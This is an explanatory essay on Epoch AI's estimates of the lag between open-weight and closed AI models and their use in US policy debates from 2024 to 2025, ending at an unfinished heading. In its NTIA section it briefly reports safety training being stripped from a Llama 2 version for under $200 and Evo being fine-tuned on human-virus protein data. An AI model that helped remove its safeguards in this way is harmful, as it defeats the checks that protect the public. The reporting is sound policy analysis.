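# Epoch AI's estimates of open-weight models in the US policy debate, 2024 to 2025

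## What Epoch measured: training compute and the one-year lag

Epoch AI is a non-profit research organisation that collects data on AI models, including who built them, when they came out, how they score on tests and how much computation their training took. In November 2024, Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch published *How far behind are open models?*, which compares models that anyone can download with models that companies keep on their own servers. Its main finding was that downloadable models trail by about one year. US officials and think tanks were then arguing over whether to restrict downloadable models, and the lag mattered because it is roughly how long a government has between first seeing a new capability and that capability becoming available to anyone.

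Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report* lists the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, among those who cited Epoch's data. It also mentions a Congressional Budget Office report that discussed Epoch's study of how far AI training could scale by 2030. These references concern Epoch's model data and scaling study, so they are not evidence that anyone in government had used the lag estimate. Donors and partners fund Epoch's work. OpenAI, whose models are counted as closed in the comparison, sponsored Epoch's mathematics test, FrontierMath.

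### Open weights and why Washington cared

A trained language model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that runs them. An open-weight model, such as Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever its licence says about use. Outsiders can use a closed model, such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, only through a service that its developer or a partner runs.

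Meta describes its Llama models as open source, which is a stronger claim than open weights. Time's *The Gap Between Open and Closed AI Models Might Be Shrinking* (2024), an article about the Epoch report, covers the dispute over that description. The definition that the Open Source Initiative published in October 2024 also requires developers to share the training code and detailed information about the training data, though not necessarily the data itself, and Llama does not meet it. Meta also makes users accept a policy that forbids military use. The licence matters little for Epoch's purposes. Epoch AI labels the French model Mistral Large 2 "Open weights (non-commercial)" and GPT-4o "API access", meaning that users send their requests to OpenAI's servers. That seems the right way to divide them if the question is who can get hold of a capability. A licence may deter a company with lawyers,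 but it does little to stop someone who already has the file and is willing to break the terms. Time noted that, days before the Epoch report came out, Reuters had reported that Chinese research institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army used an old version of Llama to develop a military tool.

Nobody can recall a model's weights after they are released. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but copies that people have already downloaded remain. The developer also cannot fix a flaw for every user at once, as the operator of a closed model can, because people running downloaded copies may never install the fix.

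Open weights also have benefits. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told Time that society needs an open version of any model that becomes basic infrastructure, so that outsiders can find the source of problems. Researchers could search the training data of Stable Diffusion 2, an open image generator, for bias and copyrighted pictures, but not that of OpenAI's DALL-E. Meta had just offered Llama to US defence and security agencies, arguing that American leadership in open models was good for the economy and security.

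Elizabeth Seger of the British think tank Demos told Time that open models need less attention if the gap between closed and open models widens, because every dangerous capability will appear first in a closed model, where a regulator has a company to deal with. If the gap narrows, she said, governments have to think much harder about whether and when to regulate open models, which have no central party to regulate. Cottier and colleagues described the lag as "a window for policymakers and AI labs" to assess new capabilities before they become openly available. That July, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration had called much the same interval the policymaking runway.

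### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch measures it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. US policy already used this measure before anyone in US policy had an estimate of the lag. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Compute thresholds appeal to regulators because a company can calculate in advance whether a model will exceed one, whereas nobody knows what a model can do until someone tests it.

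When a developer discloses how large its model is and how much text it trained on, the estimate takes one line:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. To process the token, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations. Training also requires a pass backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or four more. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, which hardly alter the total for a large language model.

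Meta disclosed that Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or some 38% of the executive order's threshold of 10^26. Meta would have needed around 41 trillion tokens to reach that threshold with a model of the same size. Epoch AI names Llama 3.1 405B and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 as the first downloadable models comparable to GPT-4 in performance, so the reporting rule did not cover the open-weight model that first caught up with GPT-4. Llama 3.1 405B used almost four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In *Data on AI Models*, Epoch AI counted roughly two new models a month above the European threshold during 2024.

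In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only part of the network, so the formula uses only the parameters active for each token. For DeepSeek-V2, Epoch AI multiplied 21 billion active parameters by 8.1 trillion tokens and by six, and got 1.02 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the model's full parameter count would give a figure that is far too high.

Many developers disclose less than this. If the hardware is known, an estimator can multiply the number of chips by the top speed of each chip, the length of the training run and the share of top speed the chips reach in practice. Ten thousand chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations if they ran for 100 days at 40% of that speed. If the hardware is secret too, the estimator has to rely on indirect evidence and judgement.

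The developer of GLM-4, a Chinese model from June 2024, said that the GLM-4 models were trained on ten trillion tokens. Epoch AI's annotator noted finding no information about parameters or compute, but the data still include an estimate of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. By the formula, that implies about 200 billion active parameters. An informed guess is reasonable, and Epoch publishes the note next to the number, but someone who copies the column without the notes won't see that the GLM-4 figure is such a guess, unlike the figure for Llama 3.1 405B. Estimates are also scarce. During 2024, Epoch AI added more than 1,200 models to its data but only about 170 new estimates of training compute.

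### How Cottier and colleagues measured the lag

Cottier and colleagues drew on hundreds of notable models released since 2018. Epoch AI counts a model as notable if it improves on the best result on a recognised test, has more than 1,000 citations, has historical relevance or has significant use. The lag depends only on the leading models, which almost always meet the first criterion, so leaving out obscure models matters little here, though it would make the sample a poor basis for describing the average open model. A more serious omission is the months a closed model may spend inside its company before release, which can't be measured by comparing release dates.

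The researchers then compared the two groups in two ways, by test results and by training compute.

Epoch compared test results using benchmarks, which are standardised sets of questions with known answers. According to Time, these included mathematics problems, general knowledge and logical reasoning. The lag on a benchmark is the time between a closed model reaching some score and the first open-weight model reaching the same score. Measuring the lag in months makes it possible to compare results from quite different tests, even if a gap of five percentage points is large on one and small on another.

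The best-known match is between GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released 16 months later, in July 2024. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that Llama also took more than a year to replicate GPT-4's capability on WeirdML, a set of hard coding tasks. However, the earliest GPT-4 in that comparison is the June 2023 version, and counting from June shortens the lag to 13 months. The choice of GPT-4 version alone changes the lag by three months, so none of these figures should be treated as accurate to the month.

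Even a well-dated match measures the lag at only one level of ability. The 16 months are how long open models took to reach GPT-4's level. By July 2024, Anthropic had already released two closed models, Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), that were well ahead of GPT-4 on the WeirdML tasks. At that point, one could only predict how long open models would take to match Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

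Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson (2025), in Epoch's *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year*, restate the 2024 finding as a gap of 5 to 22 months for open-weight models of any size. The range shows how the lag varied by benchmark, from five months on one to 22 on another, and is not a margin of error around a single lag. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open-weight models, correctly describes the range as "depending on the task".

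Cottier told Time that the lag was "about one year", a round number from the middle of a range of five to 22 months. That is a reasonable description of the field in late 2024 but a weaker planning assumption, since a policymaker usually worries about a particular capability, such as help with a cyberattack or a pathogen, and the lag for that capability could lie anywhere in the range or outside it. An agency can write a rule and consult on it in 22 months, but in five months it can perhaps only run some tests.

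The second comparison uses training compute instead of benchmark scores. It measures the lag as the time between closed developers training a model with a given amount of compute, in FLOP, and open developers doing the same. According to *Time*, Epoch included this measure because compute has historically been a good proxy for capability. Another advantage over benchmarks is that a developer cannot raise a model's training compute by preparing the model for the test.

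Estimates of training compute are least reliable for models whose developers disclose the least. If the largest closed training runs grow fourfold every year, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two misplaces a model by six months on the timeline, which is half of the one-year lag.

The other difficulty is that algorithms improve, so an open model can sometimes equal a closed one with less compute. Time reported this qualification along with the results. DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, a month after the Epoch report, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula, that makes about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B, yet Epoch classed both models as comparable to GPT-4. Ranking open models by compute alone would have put DeepSeek V3 far behind a model it roughly equalled, and a reporting threshold set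 in FLOP has the same weakness.

Somala and Emberson caution that small open models, those that fit on a single gaming card, are more likely to be optimised for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer than the scores suggest. The same bias would shorten the measured lag of any open model whose developer trained with the tests in mind. Jernite complained to Time that "capabilities" has no agreed definition, and that people can adapt an open model to uses that a closed one does not allow, sometimes with better results on the specific task. If so, an open model with the same score as a closed one may be more useful for some purposes to someone who can retrain it.

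### The Llama 4 forecast

The report also included a forecast. According to Time, the gap could shrink further if Meta released its next generation, Llama 4, with open weights, as most observers expected. *Beyond the Binary* omits this condition and says that Epoch's researchers "expect this gap to close rapidly".

Meta released the first Llama 4 models with open weights in April 2025, and the gap between open and closed models shrank. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the gap as narrower than in January 2025 and puts the leading closed models less than a year ahead on prominent benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists later estimates of three months (October 2025) and four months (May 2026), which use a different measure.

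But much of the narrowing came before Llama 4. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* of December 2024, four months before Llama 4's release, DeepSeek described the model's performance as comparable to that of leading closed models, including GPT-4o. OpenAI had released GPT-4o that May, so by DeepSeek's own account the lag for this pair was seven months. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 study that shares its title with Epoch's report but is not by Epoch, dates the smallest gap to around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. By August 2025 the highest-placed open-weight model on Chatbot Arena, a widely used ranking, came from Alibaba's Qwen series. The gap narrowed as forecast, but the forecast named the wrong company. That matters a good deal for US policy because Congress can pass a law that binds Meta but has no such power over what DeepSeek or Alibaba publishes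 in China.

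## The NTIA report of July 2024

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advises the President on telecommunications and information policy but does not regulate AI. It studied open-weight models because Executive Order 14110, which also set the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, told the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public about their risks and benefits and report back with recommendations. NTIA published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) on 30 July 2024. Epoch published its one-year estimate about three months later, so NTIA could not have used it. But the agency had asked the public how long open models take to catch up with closed ones.

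NTIA published its questions in the Federal Register (2024) on 26 February and allowed 30 days for answers. It asked whether it is possible "to generally estimate the timeframe" between the release of a closed model and that of an open model with similar performance, and how that timeframe might change. It also asked whether an amount of computation, such as 10^26 operations, would remain a useful threshold in the long term, particularly for the risks of open weights. NTIA relied heavily on the 332 comments it received, many of which came from companies and advocacy groups with a stake in the answers.

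### The marginal-risk test

The executive order limited the inquiry to "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. NTIA took this definition to exclude models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

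Within that scope, the agency counted only marginal risk, which had to meet three conditions. The risk had to be greater with open weights than with closed ones. It had to be greater than the same risk from other technology, such as search engines, or from smaller AI models. And it had to come from models not yet released and add to the risk from those people can already download, because no rule can recall weights that have already been released.

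The framework came from academic work by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, and commenters as different as Meta, Microsoft and the Center for Democracy & Technology supported it. It is meant to prevent strict rules for open models where people could do the same harm with a closed model or a web search. NTIA added that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to release another that is equally unsafe.

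NTIA reached few firm conclusions with this test. On chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, it judged that no current model, open or closed, gave more help than the internet. On cyberattacks it called the marginal risk unclear, although it noted that researchers had stripped the safety training from one version of Llama 2 for less than $200. Its firmest finding was that open models add to the risk of sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented, because anyone can adapt them to make such images without limit, while the operator of a closed model can block the requests. But the models people use for this are too small to meet the order's definition. Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of NTIA's examples, has 860 million parameters.

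Asking only about future models also makes evidence hard to get, because researchers mostly study models that are already out. NTIA warned that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after developers had released the dangerous model. It concluded that the evidence was not enough to justify restricting open weights now or to rule out restricting them later. In a fact sheet published the same day, NTIA (2024) recommended that the government watch for risks but refrain from restricting the weights of currently available systems. Under this approach, the government would collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a risk crossed one, possibly by restricting weights.

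An appendix illustrates this with the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon. Evaluators would ask how much expertise a person needs to build it with the model's help, and how hard the materials are to get. If someone with a specialised master's degree could build it with materials from a specialist supplier that faces no legal restrictions, the agency in charge would consider restricting either the models or the materials. In this example, the decision depends on what experts find when they test the model, and training compute plays no part.

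### Epoch in the endnotes

Only one of the report's 286 endnotes, note 267, names Epoch. It cites *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, which David Owen published at Epoch in June 2023. Owen examined how well training compute predicts a language model's test scores. Scores averaged over many tasks were fairly predictable, much more so than scores on single tasks. In the January 2024 paper version, forecasts across a tenfold increase in compute were off by about 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks. The typical error for individual tasks was 18 points.

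NTIA cited Owen for the modest claim that numerical measures such as parameter counts and floating-point operations are "often related to a model's technical capabilities". Owen's study supports this claim for compute. NTIA mistakenly refers to operations per second, which measures a computer's speed, when it means the total number of operations used in training. The study could not show that a model above some threshold is dangerous, but NTIA did not use it for that.

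NTIA went on to warn against relying on such measures. Better algorithms, architectures and processors may gradually make any numerical threshold outdated, so the agency saw compute as a first step in picking out models for closer scrutiny, to be combined with other factors such as training data and test results. It also pointed out that progress can both create a need for wider rules and make them unenforceable. If the same amount of compute produces a more capable model every year, a rule may need to cover smaller training runs, but nobody can enforce such a rule if a great many people can afford to train a powerful model.

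The agency's example was Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in April 2024. With 8 billion parameters, it falls below the order's definition, yet it beats the older Llama 2 70B, which falls within it, on a number of benchmarks. This is a good argument against counting parameters but a weak one against counting compute, because Meta used nearly as much compute to train the smaller model. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens and Llama 2 70B on about 2 trillion. At six operations per parameter per token, that makes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for the smaller model and 8.4 × 10^23 for the larger, so there would be little difference between the two under a FLOP threshold. DeepSeek V3, with its far smaller training run, would have been a much better example against counting compute, but it did not exist until December.

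Epoch later became more doubtful about compute too. Its *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, a collaboration with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, says that pre-training compute was a reasonable proxy for ability when the EU drafted its AI Act. Pre-training, the first stage of training, then used 90 to 99% of the total compute. The proxy has since weakened because developers rely more on distillation, in which one model learns from another's output, and on further training in reasoning. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) likewise argues that nearly every major AI regulation in force or in draft depends on an assumption about pre-training that recent events have undermined.

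NTIA also used Epoch's data indirectly at least once, without naming Epoch. Note 258 cites Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2024) to support the statement that private companies have overtaken academics in AI research. A version of that chart from April 2024 gives Epoch as its source. The data support a narrower claim than NTIA's. The chart can show that companies build more of the notable systems than universities do, but much AI research never produces one. For systems since 2020, the choice of what counts as notable is also partly subjective.

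Other citations do not establish a link to Epoch. Note 267 includes a second Our World in Data chart, of test performance against parameter counts, but NTIA does not name the data behind it. Notes 17 and 179 cite *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The paper projects that by the late 2020s or early 2030s the largest training runs could use about 1,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. NTIA used this to argue that training a model from scratch will become ever more expensive compared with adapting an existing one. Epoch also studies training compute, but that alone does not make the citation an indirect use of Epoch's work.

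### Where the lag figures came from

NTIA wrote that open models are likely to behave and perform similarly to leading closed models "within months or years". Note 32, attached to that phrase, quotes commenters on the lag.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that favoured regulation, estimated the gap between the leading open-weight models and the best closed ones at around 1.5 years, based on their benchmark scores. The quoted passage does not include the group's method for converting a difference in scores into a length of time.

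Unlearn.AI, a company that makes AI tools for clinical trials, estimated that open models took six months to a year to match OpenAI's, based on human ratings of their performance. That was already wrong for GPT-4, which no open-weight model had matched by the comment deadline, a year after its release. The company did say specialised applications might take longer.

Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, said that about 28 months passed before an open model, GPT-J from the non-profit group EleutherAI, approached the performance of OpenAI's GPT-2. It said that Llama 2 70B then rivalled GPT-3.5 after eight months, and that Falcon-180B, from a laboratory in Abu Dhabi, exceeded it after ten. Stability AI concluded that the gap was closing.

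GPT-2 is a bad starting point for that trend. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 and released the full weights that November, so anyone could download GPT-2 itself after nine months. GPT-J, with four times as many parameters, was well ahead of it by 2021. The eight-month figure for GPT-3.5 is also less reliable than it seems, because it is counted from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI had offered an earlier GPT-3.5 model since March 2022, and counting from then doubles the lag to 16 months.

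Databricks, a software company that releases open models, thought the gap might be closing but gave no number in the passage NTIA quotes. Others doubted that a general figure was possible. Meta pointed to the number of variables, including developers' business models, and Hugging Face said timelines vary with a model's usefulness and cost. EleutherAI considered funding the main obstacle for open models, and said it "can disappear at the whim of a handful of well-resourced individuals".

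EleutherAI's objection is strong because the lag at the frontier depends on very few releases. If Meta had kept Llama 3.1 405B closed, the first open-weight match for GPT-4 would probably have been DeepSeek V3, and the lag would have been 21 months instead of 16. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) suggested asking developers about their models and release plans, but conceded that they might not want to answer.

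None of the passages quoted in note 32 names Epoch. NTIA left out the internal citations from some of them, including those from Stability AI and Databricks, so the quotations don't show whether any commenter drew on Epoch's data.

NTIA did not choose among the figures, and its phrase "months or years" is compatible with all of them. This seems sensible given the weak evidence, since an exact number in the main text would have looked more reliable than the comments behind it. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B a week before the report and months after the comments closed. The Center for AI Policy's estimate was the closest to that model's 16-month lag behind GPT-4.

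### The policymaking runway

NTIA treated the lag mainly as time to prepare. It recommended that the government monitor the "policymaking runway", the time between leading closed models achieving a new capability and open-weight models matching it. Nobody can recall released weights, so a restriction works best before release, and the government has to learn of a capability while only closed models have it.

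This is why NTIA called closed models a leading indicator. If open models usually reach the same level some months later, testing today's best closed model suggests what anyone will be able to download next year. The agency recommended audits of closed models that are more capable than the best open ones, and said these should be compulsory where appropriate and where the law allows. It expected the US AI Safety Institute, then the government's main body for testing AI models, to examine leading models before and after release. It also proposed comparing open and closed models on complex tasks over time, to see when an open model is about to catch up.

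Cottier and colleagues at Epoch made a comparison of this kind that November. They described the lag as a window for policymakers, which is close to NTIA's idea, though the resemblance alone does not show that they took it from NTIA. NTIA's runway begins when a closed model achieves a capability, while Epoch counted from release, so a government that tests models before release would have somewhat longer to prepare than Epoch's figure suggests.

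The runway exists only where closed models lead open ones. In 2024 they led among general language models but not among biological design tools, which help scientists design proteins or DNA. CSET told NTIA that most of these tools are open models from academic laboratories. One of them, Evo, has about 7 billion parameters, which is also too few to meet the order's definition. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, someone fine-tuned Evo less than a month after its release on data about the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. Watching closed language models would give little warning of such developments, and NTIA acknowledged that the government would need other indicators too.

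A runway is also of little use if the government cannot act in time. NTIA admitted that the United States lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks, and building that capacity was a large part of its recommendations. It did not specify how short the runway would have to become before policy should change, and the list of recommendations in its fact sheet did not include the runway. President Trump revoked the executive order less than six months after the report, which left little time to build the monitoring programme under the policy that had called for it.

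## Think tanks, the weight-export rule and the 2025 AI Action Plan

In 2025, the federal government took a position on open-weight models twice, in an export rule from the last week of the Biden administration and in President Trump's AI Action Plan in July. Officials did not use Epoch's one-year estimate to argue for either position. Outside government, people drew opposite conclusions from the gap between open and closed models, and much of their disagreement was about things Epoch had not measured.

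### The rule on exporting model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI diffusion rule, appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025. Most of it concerned exports of AI chips, but it also created a control on model weights. A company would need a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110. The bureau would normally refuse a licence if the recipient had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 partners, such as Japan and Germany. Firms headquartered in the United States or one of these partners could store weights without a licence in most of the world, though not in China, if they met security standards. The control also covered closed models that foreign companies trained on chips made with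 US technology. It did not restrict access through a developer's own service, so a Brazilian company could still use a model whose weights it could not obtain.

The bureau chose training compute because it considered compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, and said it would consider better measures as they became available. It based this judgment on "empirical evidence compiled by leading AI researchers", whom it did not name. That phrase is too vague to count even as indirect use of Epoch's work. Epoch is an obvious candidate, since it counts the bureau among those who have cited its data, but the bureau never mentions Epoch in its explanation of the rule, and many other researchers have studied how performance grows with compute.

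The bureau let approved data-centre companies in most other countries build up chip clusters that stayed "approximately 12 months, or one generation" behind the size it expected the most advanced models to need. The bureau chose that gap as a limit on hardware. It is unrelated to Epoch's estimate of how long open-weight models take to catch up, though the two are easy to confuse.

The bureau exempted published weights altogether, concluding that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which fits Epoch's data, since Llama 3.1 405B fell well short of that. It also judged the best open-weight models less powerful than the best closed ones, partly because their developers used less compute and lacked the better algorithms that closed developers kept secret. It gave no source for this comparison, though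 Epoch's report from two months earlier would have supported it. The bureau cited NTIA's July 2024 report twice, for the exemption and for its plan to keep monitoring the risks.

The exemption also covered people who trained a published model further, if the extra training was "relatively small". The bureau allowed at least 2 × 10^25 operations for this, more than half of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

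The rule's reach would have depended on the gap between open and closed models, because the bureau also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one. It argued that nobody has a reason to steal a weaker model when a stronger one is free to download. Suppose that the largest closed models used 8 × 10^26 operations, that this figure grew fourfold every year, and that open developers needed as much compute as closed ones to reach the same level. With a one-year lag, the best open-weight model would match a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and the control would apply to every closed model above that point. With a three-month lag, Epoch AI's later average on a different measure, the control would apply only above about 5.7 × 10^26.

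The bureau described this exemption in two slightly inconsistent ways. Its explanation exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, while the legal text exempted those trained with fewer operations than someone would need to train a model as capable as the best open-weight one. The difference matters if an open developer is unusually efficient, as DeepSeek was with V3. If such a developer used 3 × 10^25 operations to match a closed model that had taken 3 × 10^26, the number needed would arguably be 3 × 10^25. Read literally, the exemption would then cover no additional models, because the rule never controlled models trained with so few operations.

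To compare models, the bureau wanted "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". Epoch later built such a measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The rule assigned the AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy to judge which open-weight model was the most powerful.

The Trump administration withdrew the AI diffusion rule in May 2025, shortly before companies would have had to start complying on 15 May. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice of withdrawal and a replacement.

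### How DeepSeek-R1 changed the question

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 with open weights on 20 January 2025, five days after the diffusion rule appeared. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), recounts that the model's ability and efficiency shocked investors. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock-market history.

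Rivalry with China was already part of US policy on AI before R1. The Bureau of Industry and Security had restricted chip exports to China since October 2022, and Trump signed an executive order on sustaining American dominance in AI on 23 January, before the fall in Nvidia's shares. R1 changed the place of open weights in that rivalry. When Epoch published its estimate in November 2024, the open-weight model that had caught up with GPT-4 was American, so an official who thought the lag too short could consider restricting Meta's releases to lengthen it. Once a Chinese company was publishing models close to the frontier, restricting American developers could leave the lag much the same and let China dominate open-weight models.

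The diffusion rule already had this difficulty. It exempted published weights whatever the developer's nationality, so a Chinese company could have trained a model above the threshold on American-designed chips and avoided the control on weights by publishing them. The bureau also compared closed models with the best open-weight model from any country, so if DeepSeek had published the strongest one, that model could have determined which closed American models companies were free to export.

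### Opposite conclusions from the same lag

A year's lag between closed and open-weight models could give the government a year to prepare. NTIA's policymaking runway rests on this idea, and the Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned similarly about exports. By slowing the spread of the strongest models, it hoped to gain "a fuller understanding of the risks posed by each generation of AI models". For this to work, someone has to test closed models for the dangerous capability, recognise it and act before an open-weight model has it too. The lag for that capability also has to be close to the average, but Epoch's figures varied widely between benchmarks. The government also needs something useful to do with the time. It would need authority over a developer to stop the release of an open-weight model, but it could fix vulnerable software or stock up on vaccines whatever the developer's nationality.

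Others conclude that a short lag makes restriction futile, because an equivalent model will soon be free to download. The bureau accepted this argument for models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Such models were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources, so it thought a control would be ineffective.

The argument that restricting American open-weight models would be futile, however, depends on how soon someone outside US jurisdiction would publish an equally capable model. Epoch's estimate does not give that figure because it pools open-weight models from all countries. Stopping Meta's release in mid-2024, for example, would probably have delayed the first open-weight match for GPT-4 by five months, until DeepSeek V3. People who accept Epoch's estimate could still disagree about such a restriction, depending on whether they expect defenders to make good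 use of those five months.

A newer argument is that the United States needs better open-weight models because China leads in them. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, argues that US progress in AI research will fall behind until the United States and its partners invest directly in training stronger open models. Epoch's estimate of a one-year lag cannot support this argument because it measures the gap between open and closed models, which can shrink while the gap between American and Chinese open-weight models widens. A Chinese lead in test scores is not enough either, because the argument works only if people choose models largely for their ability, a country gains something important when others build on its models, and American companies will not release enough good open models without help.

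The evidence that people are choosing Chinese models is fairly good. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, against 15.8% for American ones. The margin is small, but in September 2025, 63% of new modified models on the site were based on Chinese models. Nobody has a complete count of use, because anyone can run an open-weight model on their own machines. Some of the adoption figures in their brief also come through the ATOM Project, which has a position in the debate, although the underlying data are Hugging Face's.

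The brief gives less support to the idea that better American models would win these users back. It attributes the appeal of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 to their being free to adapt, cheap to run and good enough for many purposes, even where other models performed better. If so, a more capable American model with a restrictive licence or high running costs might win few of them back.

### What the documents cited

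*Beyond DeepSeek*, published in December 2025, is a confirmed direct use of Epoch's work, though of the ECI and not the one-year lag. Meinhardt and colleagues reproduced an Epoch chart of models' scores over time, with closed models in grey and open-weight ones coloured by country, to support the claim that Chinese models were catching up with American and other international ones. The chart can support that claim because it puts models from different countries on one scale. They did not express the gap in months.

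They also kept the main caveats, warning that developers often report their own benchmark results, that companies can game public rankings, and that benchmarks often fail to measure what they are meant to. They noted that the US government's testing centre had found many leading models performing differently in independent tests from what their developers reported. They still thought an index such as the ECI was useful for comparing models, which seems a fair use of it. But these warnings are about benchmarks in general and do not show how uncertain a particular ECI score is.

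Advocates of open models could cite Epoch's estimate of the lag in early 2025, when the White House asked for advice on its Action Plan. According to Just Security, respondents by the March deadline included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Washington research groups such as the Center for a New American Security and CSET. Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025) reports that the White House published more than 10,000 comments, many of them in favour of open-source AI. Reading a few of these comments is not enough to establish how often commenters relied on Epoch.

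Hugging Face (2025), which hosts open models and so has a stake in them, did not cite Epoch in its comment. It claimed that open models "have caught up to and in certain cases, surpassed" closed ones, which is much stronger than Epoch's data would have supported. Its main example was OlympicCoder, a small model of its own that it said beat Anthropic's Claude 3.7. Hugging Face described this as a win in mathematics in one part of the comment, but as a win in coding in another part and in its blog summary, *AI Policy @🤗: Response to the White House AI Action Plan RFI* (2025). Either way, a win at one kind of task does not show that open models have caught up in general. Hugging Face also wrote in the comment of "an accelerating path to parity", which suggests that open models had not yet caught up.

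Yacine Jernite, one of the comment's three signatories, complained to Time that "capabilities" is a vague term. His objection applies as much to the claim that open models have caught up as to Epoch's average.

Hugging Face used its claim to support requests for public computing power for open-source projects, more shared data and an expansion of the National AI Research Resource, a programme that gives researchers access to computers and data. It also cited lower costs and the freedom to adapt a model, neither of which depends on the lag. It did not use the claim to argue that restrictions were futile. OpenAI's submission, written by Lehane (2025), opened with the rivalry between countries. Its cover carried a sentence from Trump's January order about the policy to "sustain and enhance America's global dominance".

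### The Action Plan

Trump launched the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July 2025. Its section "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI" comes under the first pillar, on accelerating innovation. The section's opening argument, reproduced with comments in the newsletter Interconnects, is that startups can use open models flexibly without depending on the provider of a closed one. The administration also wanted "leading open models founded on American values". It thought open models could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research, so it considered them to have "geostrategic value" (FedScoop, 2025).

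This argument does not mention Epoch or any estimate of the lag, and it does not depend on one. A startup benefits from being able to modify a model whether the best closed model is three months ahead or a year. A model can also become a standard without being the most capable if it is good enough and easy to adopt. The lag would matter if open models fell so far behind that few people wanted to build on them, or if the administration had to weigh the benefits against the danger of making a particular capability available to everyone.

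Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) called the move towards American open-source AI a surprise, and a possible opportunity for countries such as the United Kingdom. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) also found the support unexpected, because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge the United States shared. Chinese developers can also download American open models. The plan changed restrictions less than these reactions suggest. NTIA had already advised against restricting existing open weights, and the diffusion rule had exempted them, but the White House's desire for more open models was new.

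The AI Action Plan left the decision to release with developers, so its aim of having leading open models depended on what American companies chose to publish. On 4 December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues found that the highest-placed American open-weight model on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, behind 22 models from five Chinese developers. Their brief also gives scores on an index of ten tests from the company Artificial Analysis, where only three of those 22 models scored higher than gpt-oss-120b.

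## How the lag changes with what is measured

Epoch's published estimate of the lag fell from about a year in November 2024 to three months in October 2025. Open developers did gain on closed developers in that time, but Epoch had also changed how it measured the lag, and researchers using other tests still found lags of eight months or more in 2026.

### From single tests to an index

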